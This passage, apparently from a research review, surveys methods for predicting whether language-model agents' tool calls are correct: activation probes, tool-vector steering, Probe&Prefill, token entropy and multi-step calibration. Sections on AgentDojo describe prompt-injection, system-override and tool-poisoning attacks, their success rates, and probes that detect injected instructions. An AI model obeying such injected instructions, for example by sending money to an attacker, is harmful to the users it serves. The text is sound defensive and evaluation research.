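But the two models make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 47% of its Berkeley calls wrong, and 79% of those errors were arguments of the wrong type. Hermes-3 got 16% wrong, and less than a third of those were type errors. A probe can probably learn one frequent formatting error more easily than various rare ones, so the comparison doesn't show that training on tool use hides errors from a probe. A schema check would catch the type errors anyway, so it would be more informative to compare only the wrong values in each model.

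### How many correct calls a probe stops

Yeats and colleagues report the share of correct calls that a probe flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the wrong ones, because a developer can't tell from AUROC how many false alarms to expect. In the later layers, this share averaged about 34% for the 70B models and between 50% and 60% for the 8B models.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong:

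| | 70B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls stopped | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong calls run | 10 | 10 |
| Correct calls stopped | 306 | 450 to 540 |
| Correct calls run | 594 | 360 to 450 |
| Share of stopped calls that are wrong | 23% | 14% to 17% |

With the 70B model, the probe stops more than three correct calls for every wrong one, so using it is better than running every call only when a wrong call does more than 3.4 times as much harm as a correct call does good. If a correct call adds 1 point and a wrong call subtracts 1, running every call averages 0.80 points per call and using the probe averages 0.58. If a wrong call subtracts 9, running every call averages 0 and using the probe averages 0.50. For the 8B models, the threshold is 5 to 6 times as much harm.

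These figures apply to a threshold that catches 90% of errors, and another threshold could earn more at a given level of risk. They are also imprecise. The false-alarm rate for the 70B models has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a rate of 20% (180 correct calls stopped) or 48% (432) wouldn't be unusual. In a test set with 20 errors, the threshold is set where the probe catches the 18th, so one or two unusual calls can shift it a lot.

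The false-alarm rates do show that the probes use more than the programming language. Without a probe, an agent could catch 90% of the errors by holding back every Java and JavaScript call and enough randomly chosen Python calls. This would also stop 69% to 83% of the correct calls, depending on the model. The 8B probes stop somewhat fewer correct calls than that, and the 70B probes stop far fewer.

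False alarms make up a larger share of stopped calls as models make fewer errors. When Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on 100 single-turn Berkeley requests, GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.4 both got 96% right. At that accuracy, 1,000 calls would include 40 errors, and a probe with the same 34% false-alarm rate would stop 326 correct calls to catch 36 wrong ones. Only OpenAI could build such a probe for these two models, because their weights aren't public.

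Errors are much more common in longer tasks. The same eight models got 39% to 77% of the Berkeley multi-turn requests right. Yeats and colleagues tested only single-turn calls. In Bhandari and Lingthep's study of multi-step agents, token entropy did better than a probe.

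## Reading which tool a model will choose and whether it needs one

A probe that estimates whether a whole call is correct doesn't show what is wrong with it. Two studies from May 2026 used activations to make more specific predictions, one about which tool the model will call and the other about whether it needs a tool at all. Both use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so their predictions are ready before the model writes the call.

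### One vector per tool

The method in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* needs only two or three example requests per tool and no training. The researchers run each tool's examples through the model and average the hidden states at the last prompt token to get one vector per tool. For a new request, they predict the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state.

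Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the vector for `get_weather` is (4, 2) and the vector for `send_email` is (1, 4). A new request with the hidden state (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 to the weather tool and 0.54 to the email tool, so the prediction is `get_weather`.

The same vectors can change the call, a technique that researchers call steering. They add part of the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden state h:

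h_new = h + α · (v_email − v_weather)

With α at 0.7, the state (3, 1) becomes (0.9, 2.4). Its similarity is now 0.73 to the weather tool and 0.99 to the email tool, so the model should call `send_email`. The weights stay the same, and the model writes the rest of the call as usual.

### What steering shows

The main experiment uses a list of 15 tools, giving 210 pairs of an original tool and a target. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model write the target's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. In a control on three of the models, adding random vectors of the same length led the model to name the target in at most 3 of the 210 pairs. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the added vector, not just on disturbing the hidden state.

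Many of the failures occur because some tools' names start with the same token. Steering at the last layer changes only that first token, and four of the 15 tools start with "get". If the target is `get_news` and the request is about the weather, the model writes "get", as it would have anyway, and then "weather". Steering can therefore succeed on at most 165 of the 210 combinations, and the three best models reached 161 to 163.

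A probe may predict the tool from information that has no influence on the call, such as the topic of the request. Unlike a probe, steering can show that a direction in the hidden state influences the call, if changing the state along that direction changes the call.

But at the last layer, steering might work only by making the first token of the target's name more likely. Forcing the model to write that token switched even more calls than steering did. The middle layers are more informative. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, steering switched 92 of 210 calls, while a direction that only favoured the target's name over the original tool's switched 22 of 198. The corresponding counts were 125 and 49 for Qwen 3 4B, and 53 and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The tool vectors therefore seem to represent part of the choice before the model favours a particular word.

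### The model's choice or the topic of the request

The topic is less of a problem when all the tools deal with the same subject. The researchers trained a probe on customer-service conversations from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, to predict which tool the model was about to call. Across five models, it was right for 61% to 89% of calls, compared with 22% to 38% for always guessing the most common tool. The airline has 14 tools, but the test covers only the five to nine that each model called at least ten times. The test sets are also tiny, and the 89% is 25 of 28 calls.

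On Berkeley requests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no training in following instructions, named the right tool only 10% of the time, but the closest tool vector was right 82% of the time. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 3% and 75%. These models may represent the right tool before they have learned to write the call, or their hidden states may simply reflect what the request is about, since a small text encoder given only the request was right 81% of the time. In instruction-tuned models, the tool vectors found the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests, while the models themselves named it for 90% to 95%.

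To separate the model's choice from the topic, the researchers gave models the same request twice, with the tools listed in a different order each time. Sometimes the model chose a different tool the second time. On Gemma 3 4B, the closest tool vector matched the model's choice under the same order in 172 cases and its choice under the other order in 75. The counts were 76 and 76 on Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 on Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma's result is clear evidence that the tool vectors follow the model's choice.

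### A small gap as a warning

In the earlier example, a hidden state of (2, 2) has similarities of 0.95 and 0.86 to the two tools. The gap is only 0.09, compared with 0.45 for the state (3, 1). The model might be more likely to pick the wrong tool when the gap is small, which would make the gap a confidence signal.

This gap is the hidden-state score that succeeded on the Berkeley benchmark mostly because of which tool lists had example requests. Each model also chose the wrong tool only 10 to 19 times there. Comparing the output probabilities of the two most likely tool names ranked the errors better, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, compared with at most 0.79 for the gap. That comparison takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while the gap adds less than a tenth of a millisecond.

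MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools for each request, is a better test because every tool has example requests and each model made more than 250 errors on 995 requests. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Gap between tool vectors | First-token probabilities | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

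The second column compares the probabilities of the first tokens of the two leading tool names, which takes as little compute as the gap. The text encoder compares the request with the tools' descriptions and doesn't use the language model. The gap doesn't consistently beat either method, and on Qwen it is close to chance. Reading a middle layer after the start of the answer raised Qwen's score to 0.83, but the researchers chose this variant after seeing the results, and it lowered Llama's score to 0.77.

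The gap would also be of limited use to an agent. On Gemma 3 4B, holding back the 30% of MetaTool calls with the smallest gaps would stop 158 of the 284 wrong calls, but also 140 correct ones. If a correct call scores 1, a wrong call scores −1 and a withheld call scores 0, the average score rises only from 0.43 to 0.45. Switching doubtful calls to the tool whose vector is closest is worse than leaving them alone. When the researchers did this for a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's Berkeley calls, it corrected one call and made 26 correct calls wrong.

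### The right tool with the wrong arguments

Even perfectly predicting which tool a model will choose would miss most wrong calls. For example, most of the errors that Yeats and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B's calls were in the arguments.

The hidden state before the tool's name may contain little about the arguments, since the model writes them later. The researchers tried to steer Gemma 3 4B to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while calling the same tool, but the argument stayed the same in all 30 attempts. They steered only at the last prompt token, so steering at the argument itself might still work.

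When steering changes the tool, the model often writes suitable argument names but gives them made-up values. For example, after steering turned a request for a 7am alarm into a request for directions, Gemma wrote a route to the "nearest hospital".

### Predicting whether a tool is needed

Models often call tools for tasks they could do without them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of tasks that range from easy to nearly impossible without a tool. The easy tasks include adding 20 and 20, naming the capital of France, and predicting the output of one line of code. The hard ones include multiplying numbers in the trillions, looking up a fact about an invented organization, and predicting the output of a long loop.

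*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) labels tasks by having each model try them without tools. If a model fails a task, it is labeled as needing a tool for that task. The labels differ between models because, as the paper points out, a weaker model may need a tool for a problem that a stronger one can solve alone.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states of all layers. Trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others, it predicted whether a task needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. With only 90 training tasks, it still reached 0.81 to 0.89. The probe could help prevent unnecessary calls, but it doesn't estimate the probability that a call is correct, since a necessary call can have the wrong arguments.

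The probe may rely partly on obvious features of the text, such as very long numbers. Its AUROC was at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, but tasks of the same level still differ in type, so these features could still help it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. A classifier that uses only the text would be a useful comparison, given how well a text encoder predicted the right tool in the other study.

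### Probe&Prefill

Probe&Prefill uses this prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's answer. If the probability of needing a tool is below a threshold, the answer starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then generates the rest of the answer, which may not follow that sentence.

At a threshold of 0.5, this reduced tool calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. An earlier abstract of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* put the reduction at 48%, possibly because the average saving is 0.48 calls per task. The results vary widely between models:

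| Model | AUROC of the probe | Change in tool calls | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | −21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | −34% | +5.2 |

The method works reasonably well on the Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers accuracy by almost ten points even though the probe's predictions are good. The gain on Llama-3.3-70B probably has little to do with the probe, because raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed the number of calls or the accuracy. The two opening sentences seem to have had about the same effect.

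Simple instructions did worse on average. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary saved about 4% of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Telling them that tools are expensive saved nearly as many calls as Probe&Prefill but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

### Asking the model instead

The researchers also told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced tool calls by 28% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Probe&Prefill with a threshold of 0.3 reduced calls by 32% without lowering accuracy.

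When the Llama models reasoned first, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% on the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% on the 70B model. The researchers take this as evidence that the hidden states contain knowledge the models can't express. But the models often wrote that they intended to use a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Those failures were in carrying out the decision, so they don't show that the stated decision was wrong. *ASA* (2026) describes a more general form of this weakness, in which small changes in the setting can stop a call from running even when the model still represents the intention to make it.

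A fairer comparison on Qwen3-4B used different signals to choose between the same two opening sentences. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's answer to whether it could solve the task without tools, and 85.6% with the probability that its first token would start a tool call. The model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, produced so many ties that three of its five thresholds gave identical results. At a stricter threshold, stated confidence reached 82.4% accuracy with 0.52 calls per task, while the probe reached 84.8% with 0.46. The probe had the advantage of 900 labelled tasks, and the comparison covers only one model.

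Models call unnecessary tools even though their hidden states may show that no tool is needed. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) suggests that this happens because models have a built-in bias towards calling, which applies even when the activations favour neither option. If so, the activations contain useful information, but the model applies the wrong threshold to it. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that changing the activations along a single direction can raise or lower the rate of calls, so it may be possible to correct such a bias directly.

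### Longer tasks

The tool vectors did not clearly help in conversations with several calls. In 20 airline tasks from τ-bench, the researchers replaced the tool the model chose with the one whose vector was closest whenever the two differed and the replacement fitted the schema. With these replacements, Gemma 3 12B completed 5 tasks instead of 11, and Qwen 3 8B completed 6 instead of 10. Two other models also did worse, while Qwen 3 4B completed 11 instead of 10. With so few tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant.

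Probe&Prefill had mixed results on When2Tool tasks that require three calls in a row, each depending on the one before. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.80 on Llama-3.3-70B. With the best threshold for each model, Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls and its accuracy rose from 82% to 85%. On Qwen3-14B, the method cut calls by 34%, but having the model reason first cut them by 47% with almost the same accuracy. The two Llama models made more calls than before and gained 18 to 20 points of accuracy, because they had been using tools too rarely.

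The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of questions that it could answer with or without a web search. The probe trained on When2Tool had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.80 on these questions, compared with 0.95 on When2Tool itself. Probes trained on the new questions reduced searches most on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 670 to 297, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. A prompt telling the model that it must use tools achieved much of that reduction without a probe, lowering searches to 312 with an accuracy of 36.0%.

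## Multi-step agents and adversarial conditions: where token entropy beat a probe

An agent that books a trip or pays bills makes several tool calls in a row, and some of the text it reads along the way may come from an attacker. In November 2026, Bhandari and Lingthep tested whether a probe can detect wrong calls in that setting. Token entropy did better than the probe in every model and condition. However, the probe read a hidden state from before the model wrote the call, while entropy came from the call itself, so the comparison isn't a fair test of probes that read finished calls.

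### The AgentDojo test

AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents that use simulated tools, with four task suites: Workspace, Banking, Travel and Slack. Bhandari and Lingthep ran each task in a benign condition and three adversarial ones. Generally, prompt injection hides instructions in data that the agent reads, system override adds instructions presented as replacements for the agent's own, and tool poisoning tampers with information from the tools. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V-Flash. Each run had at most eight tool steps, and a step counted as correct only if its calls matched the reference calls in number, order, tool and arguments.

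The probe is a logistic regression trained only on benign runs. This is realistic, because a developer can collect benign runs but not attacks that nobody has invented yet. Bhandari and Lingthep divided 96 tasks into five groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other four.

These are the AUROCs for steps in which the model made a call:

| Model | Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Mean token log-probability | Sampling consistency |
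|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Benign | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 7B | System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| Qwen 7B | Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| GLM 9B | Benign | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| GLM 9B | Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| GLM 9B | System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
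| GLM 9B | Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Qwen 14B | Benign | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Qwen 14B | Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Qwen 14B | System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| Qwen 14B | Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

The probe's AUROC averages 0.65 over the twelve rows, and entropy's averages 0.76. The probe was already well behind in benign runs of Qwen 7B, so attacks alone don't explain the gap. Prompt injection and tool poisoning changed the probe's AUROC by less than 0.04 in each model. Only system override clearly hurt the probe, by far the most in Qwen 14B, where its AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.431. Entropy's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its benign value under every attack.

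An AUROC of 0.431 is worse than guessing, but with only 309 calls, a probe with no information could score that low by chance. The score may have dropped because system override changes the agent's instructions, which changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Weights fitted to benign prompts may then respond to the new instructions instead of the difficulty of the step. Bhandari and Lingthep leave the cause open, and this explanation doesn't account for the much smaller drops in the other two models.

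### Six significant differences out of 72

Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probe with three other measures in twelve combinations of model and condition, using both AUROC and average precision. That makes 72 comparisons, 36 for each metric. Even if the probe were exactly as good as the other measures, testing at the usual 5% level would produce about two "significant" differences among 36.

They used Holm's correction to guard against this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two measures were equally good. The smallest has to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Six differences passed, all for Qwen 14B under system override, where each of the three output-based measures beat the probe on both metrics.

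The other gaps, including the one between 0.621 and 0.799, are therefore only suggestive. Entropy and token probability beat the probe in all twelve rows, and sampling consistency beat it in eight, but the rows share tasks and models, so they aren't twelve independent confirmations.

The test may also have been too strict. It randomly swaps the probe's scores with the other measure's for whole tasks, then checks how often the resulting gap is as large as the observed one. Bhandari and Lingthep don't mention putting the scores on a common scale first. If they didn't, swapping a probability of 0.6 for an entropy of 0.05 would distort the rankings and could hide real differences. In their second analysis, which calculates intervals for all 72 gaps together, 22 of the intervals exclude zero.

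### Little training data

The probe had little training data. The three models supplied 1,027 benign training records, or about 340 each, and Bhandari and Lingthep trained a separate probe for each step number that had data from at least three tasks. With a fifth of the tasks held out, the second-step probe for Qwen 7B would have had at most 77 examples, one per task, to fit 3,584 weights. A shortage of labels doesn't always ruin a probe. ACUTE did well with 25 labelled calls, but it used hidden states from the finished call.

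The training also gave correct and wrong steps equal total weight. If 40% of first steps and 80% of sixth steps are wrong, and a separate probe is trained this way for each step, the probes' scores don't reflect that sixth steps are wrong more often. The scores then rank steps poorly when one AUROC is computed over all of them.

The labels may also count acceptable calls as wrong. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of wrong calls, and the reported values suggest that more than half the calls were labeled wrong even in benign runs. Since the order has to match, an agent that does two harmless lookups in the opposite order could be marked wrong on both. This problem affects all four measures, though not necessarily equally.

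### Reading before or after the call

The probe's position matters most. It reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes the call. In the tennis example, it would read the state after the question about Serena Williams but before the model wrote "venus". It could detect that the model was likely to make a mistake on this request, but not the mistake itself. Entropy and token probability cover every token of the call, including the wrong name.

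Using the last layer makes this worse. The model chooses its next token from that layer's state, and at the start of a call that token may be the same opening symbol whether the arguments turn out right or wrong.

The experiment therefore shows that a simple measure of the finished call can beat a last-layer probe that runs before the model writes the call. It doesn't show that the finished call's activations are less informative than its token probabilities. MICE, ACUTE and the probes of Healy and colleagues all use the finished call. A system that decides whether to run a call also gains little from probing early, because it can wait until the model has written the call.

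A probe can sometimes predict success well before the model starts generating. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But every example was a different task, so the probe could have done well by recognizing hard problems.

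A fair test would compute all the signals from the same finished calls, as Yeats and colleagues did with their probes and perplexity, in each of AgentDojo's four conditions. It would also take activations at the last prompt token, from the same layers, to measure how much the token position matters. Training a classifier on the token entropies and probabilities, with and without the activations, would show whether the activations improve its predictions.

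Entropy also depends on where in the run it is measured. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) found that, in 500 runs of a coding agent, entropy was high while the model reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write the action. An average over both would mostly reflect the reasoning. Bhandari and Lingthep avoided this by using only the tokens of the call. *AlphaDiana* reports that entropy often falls after a tool returns its result, whether the final answer is right or wrong, so a fall in entropy during a run is not a sign that the run is going well.

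### Detecting an attack or a wrong call

Probes can detect an attack very accurately from a model's activations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, also used AgentDojo and read the hidden state just before the model's response. Their probes predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, regardless of what the agent did next. The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were new to the probe. These scores are slightly too high because the researchers used the same test data to pick each model's best layer.

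The models often obeyed the injected instructions anyway. In difficult settings, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 34.6% of the time against Qwen3.5-27B. When the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues started the model's response with a short piece of reasoning about injected instructions, which cut the success rates to 2.9% and 0%.

An attack detector can't replace an estimate of whether a call is correct. If an agent reads an email with an injected instruction, ignores it and makes the call the user wanted, the detector should raise an alarm even though the call is fine. It also shouldn't catch a mistyped account number when nobody is attacking the agent. The best point at which to read the activations may also differ, since Dong and colleagues found that the attack signal weakened once the model had written the call.

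Bhandari and Lingthep give calls that obey an attacker the same label as ordinary mistakes and don't report the two separately. Entropy's AUROC was about the same with and without attacks, so most of the errors it detected may have been ordinary ones. A model could write a call that transfers money to an attacker's account with full confidence, and entropy would miss it.

### Twenty calls in a row

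If each call has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that 20 calls are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 90% per call, the threshold for high risk, that chance falls to 12%. An agent needs 99.5% per call to have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right.

False alarms add up in the same way. If errors are independent, a check that wrongly stops 5% of correct calls would interrupt 64% of 20-call runs in which every call is correct. At the 34% false-alarm rate that Yeats and colleagues found for 70B models, about one such run in 4,000 would finish without an interruption.

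But errors usually aren't independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an extreme example in which two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the chance that both succeed is 1/2. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4 in both cases, even though each is perfectly calibrated. In general, for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

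P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With 95% for each step and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 92.6%, compared with 90.25% for independent steps.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, while the actual chance of 20 correct steps was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. Errors cluster in some runs, so more runs have no errors than the multiplied rates suggest.

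Poor calibration can distort the estimate for a chain of steps more than dependence between their errors does. In chains of four questions, multiplying the model's stated confidences gave a far too high estimate for the whole chain. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence at individual steps shifted the product by 0.47, while dependence shifted it by only 0.05. A developer who wants to multiply probabilities should therefore calibrate the individual ones first. The exact probability for the chain is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps were correct.

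A run can also succeed despite a wrong step. In ALFWorld, the agents got back to where they had been before the error in about 60% of the runs with an error. Yet only 10% of those runs succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the agents had used up too many of their 50 steps. The first error came early, about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. An estimator that catches this first error before the call executes would save the most steps.

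### Predicting whether a whole run will fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of each finished action to predict whether the run would eventually fail. They compared the probes with a classifier that used the action's token probabilities, its length and any error messages. In crafting and shopping tasks, the probes were informative from the first round, while the other classifier became informative only from about the third or fourth. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail cut the number of generated tokens by up to 60%, with a target of keeping 90% of the successful runs.

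Here activations beat token probabilities, the opposite of Bhandari and Lingthep's result. The probe read the finished action this time, but it also had a different target, which matters because an agent can make a correct call in a run that later fails.

The probes may also have detected hard tasks more than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, although it can't distinguish a successful run from a failed one on the same task.

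They then trained hidden-state probes on 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each. When they compared only attempts at the same task, the average AUROC in the first ten turns was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Their test could only detect an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, so a weaker signal is still possible. The models were different from those in the study by Ruan and colleagues, and the tasks were much longer. That study made eight attempts at each crafting task, so the same comparison could be run on its data.

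A probe that detects only how hard a request is can still give good reason to hold back a payment, if hard requests make wrong payments more likely. But deciding whether to abandon a run and start again requires information about that particular run. In simulations based on recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

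### Carrying confidence from step to step

The simplest way to score a run is to combine the scores of its steps, but how they are combined can reverse the result. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested this with token probabilities in customer-service and other tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the first turn's score had an AUROC of 0.23, while the average over all turns had 0.73. For GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn's score did better than the average, 0.61 to 0.38. The datasets have only 50 to 200 tasks, so chance explains part of this, but a developer can't assume that one way of combining scores suits every agent.

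Other methods model how uncertainty spreads from step to step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) identifies SAUP and UProp as the first such methods. SAUP weights each step according to the agent's situation, and UProp separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* trains a calibrator on features of the whole run.

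Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, presented at the ACL language-technology conference, suggests lowering confidence when a tool returns something the model didn't expect. The confidence at step t is:

c_t = δ · r_t + (1 − δ) · c_(t−1) · γ

Here r_t is a raw score for the current step, based on token scores and attention in the model's reasoning, and δ sets its weight. The factor γ compares the previous tool result with the model's prediction, using categories such as success, error and empty. When the result falls into a single category, Mao's formula for γ reduces to the probability the model assigned to that category.

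Suppose δ is 0.4, the raw score is 0.9 and the previous confidence was 0.8. If the model gave success a probability of 0.8 and the tool succeeded, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.74. If the tool instead returned an error that the model had given a probability of 0.1, the new confidence is 0.41.

This responds sensibly to surprises, but the result isn't the probability that all the steps so far are correct. With γ at 0.8, if every raw score is 0.9 and every tool succeeds as expected, the confidence settles at 0.69 however long the run lasts. The scores would need calibration on completed runs before an agent could compare them with a threshold. A probe's probability for each call could replace the raw score, though Mao doesn't propose this.

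Mao also plans to group tools into types, such as search and calculation, and look for patterns in how confidence changes within and between types. In one example, average confidence was 0.93 in a successful run and 0.88 in a failed one, but in the failed run confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.61 in a single step before recovering. A rule against drops of more than 0.25 would have flagged it. These two runs only illustrate the idea, and the finished experiments on this confidence method cover reasoning problems without tools. On one set of mathematics questions, the method that carries confidence forward had a calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the best alternative.

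## Judging a call without access to activations

Developers who build agents on closed models can't use probes, but they can judge a call using measures taken from the model's output, check it against the environment in which it would run, or have a second model review it. Some of these methods catch errors that a probe can't, so they are also useful to developers who have the weights.

### Uncertainty measures designed for function calls

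Raw confidence can be low for reasons unrelated to whether a call is correct. Suppose a model is certain about everything in `forecast_weather(location="Sydney", days=5)` except whether to use single or double quotation marks. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the raw confidence is 0.5, even though both versions would work.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tried to avoid this by counting only the tokens where a different choice could change whether the call is right. These tokens select the function, its arguments and their values, or determine whether the call ends or continues. They found these tokens using rules based on the call's syntax, so the method needs no labelled examples. In one model's calls, the rules kept 54% of the tokens.

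They tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 Python requests from the Berkeley benchmark. These are the average AUROCs:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.76 |
| Raw confidence, selected tokens only | 0.78 |
| Least probable token | 0.72 |
| Average log-probability | 0.71 |
| Entropy of ten samples, grouped by exact text | 0.72 |
| Entropy of ten samples, grouped by structure | 0.74 |
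| Asking the model whether the call is correct | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 |

Selecting tokens didn't improve the ranking by a statistically significant amount, but it reduced smECE from 0.147 to 0.091. Raw confidence was mostly too low, and leaving out tokens raises it. A developer with labelled calls could also correct the low confidence with the histogram method.

Raw confidence did much better here than token probabilities did in the seven-model comparison by Noël and colleagues. It therefore seems to be much harder for a probe to beat raw confidence with some models, requests and labels than with others.

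The entropy scores describe how widely ten sampled calls spread over groups of equivalent calls. If six samples put the location first and four put the number of days first, grouping by exact text gives two groups and an entropy of 0.67. Grouping by syntax tree ignores the order of the arguments, so all ten samples form one group with an entropy of 0. This is more sensible and raised the AUROC slightly, but it still did no better than raw confidence, which needs only one call. When Ye and colleagues drew 30 samples or made the sampling more random, grouping by syntax tree matched raw confidence on requests that the tools could answer.

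Sampling helps less with tool calls than with ordinary questions because models are surer of what to write. The average token probability was 0.97 in the calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to factual questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added `year=1882`, an argument that the reference call doesn't contain. The samples all contained it too, so their entropy gave no warning, while the probability of the token `year` was slightly reduced. (The sculpture does usually carry that date, so the "error" may have been harmless.)

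Ye and colleagues also calculated how much an agent gains by holding back the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence on the selected tokens. On requests with a single available function, accuracy among the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96%. Out of 1,000 calls, this would stop about 52 of the 80 wrong ones, but also 248 correct ones. Holding these calls back is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong call is nearly five times the benefit of a correct one. On harder requests, which needed several calls and included unnecessary functions, accuracy rose from 79% to 86%, and the harm needs to be only about 1.7 times the benefit.

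Each token of the call has its own probability, so token probabilities can reveal uncertainty about a single argument that an average over hidden states would obscure. They don't help when the model assigns a wrong value a probability close to 1. A probe could catch that mistake if the hidden states differ from those of correct calls.

### Stated confidence after using a tool

Using a tool can distort the confidence that a model states. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-3B in three conditions: answering without tools, using a tool because it was prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

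The table gives the average confidence that the model stated on questions it got wrong in all three conditions:

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
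| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

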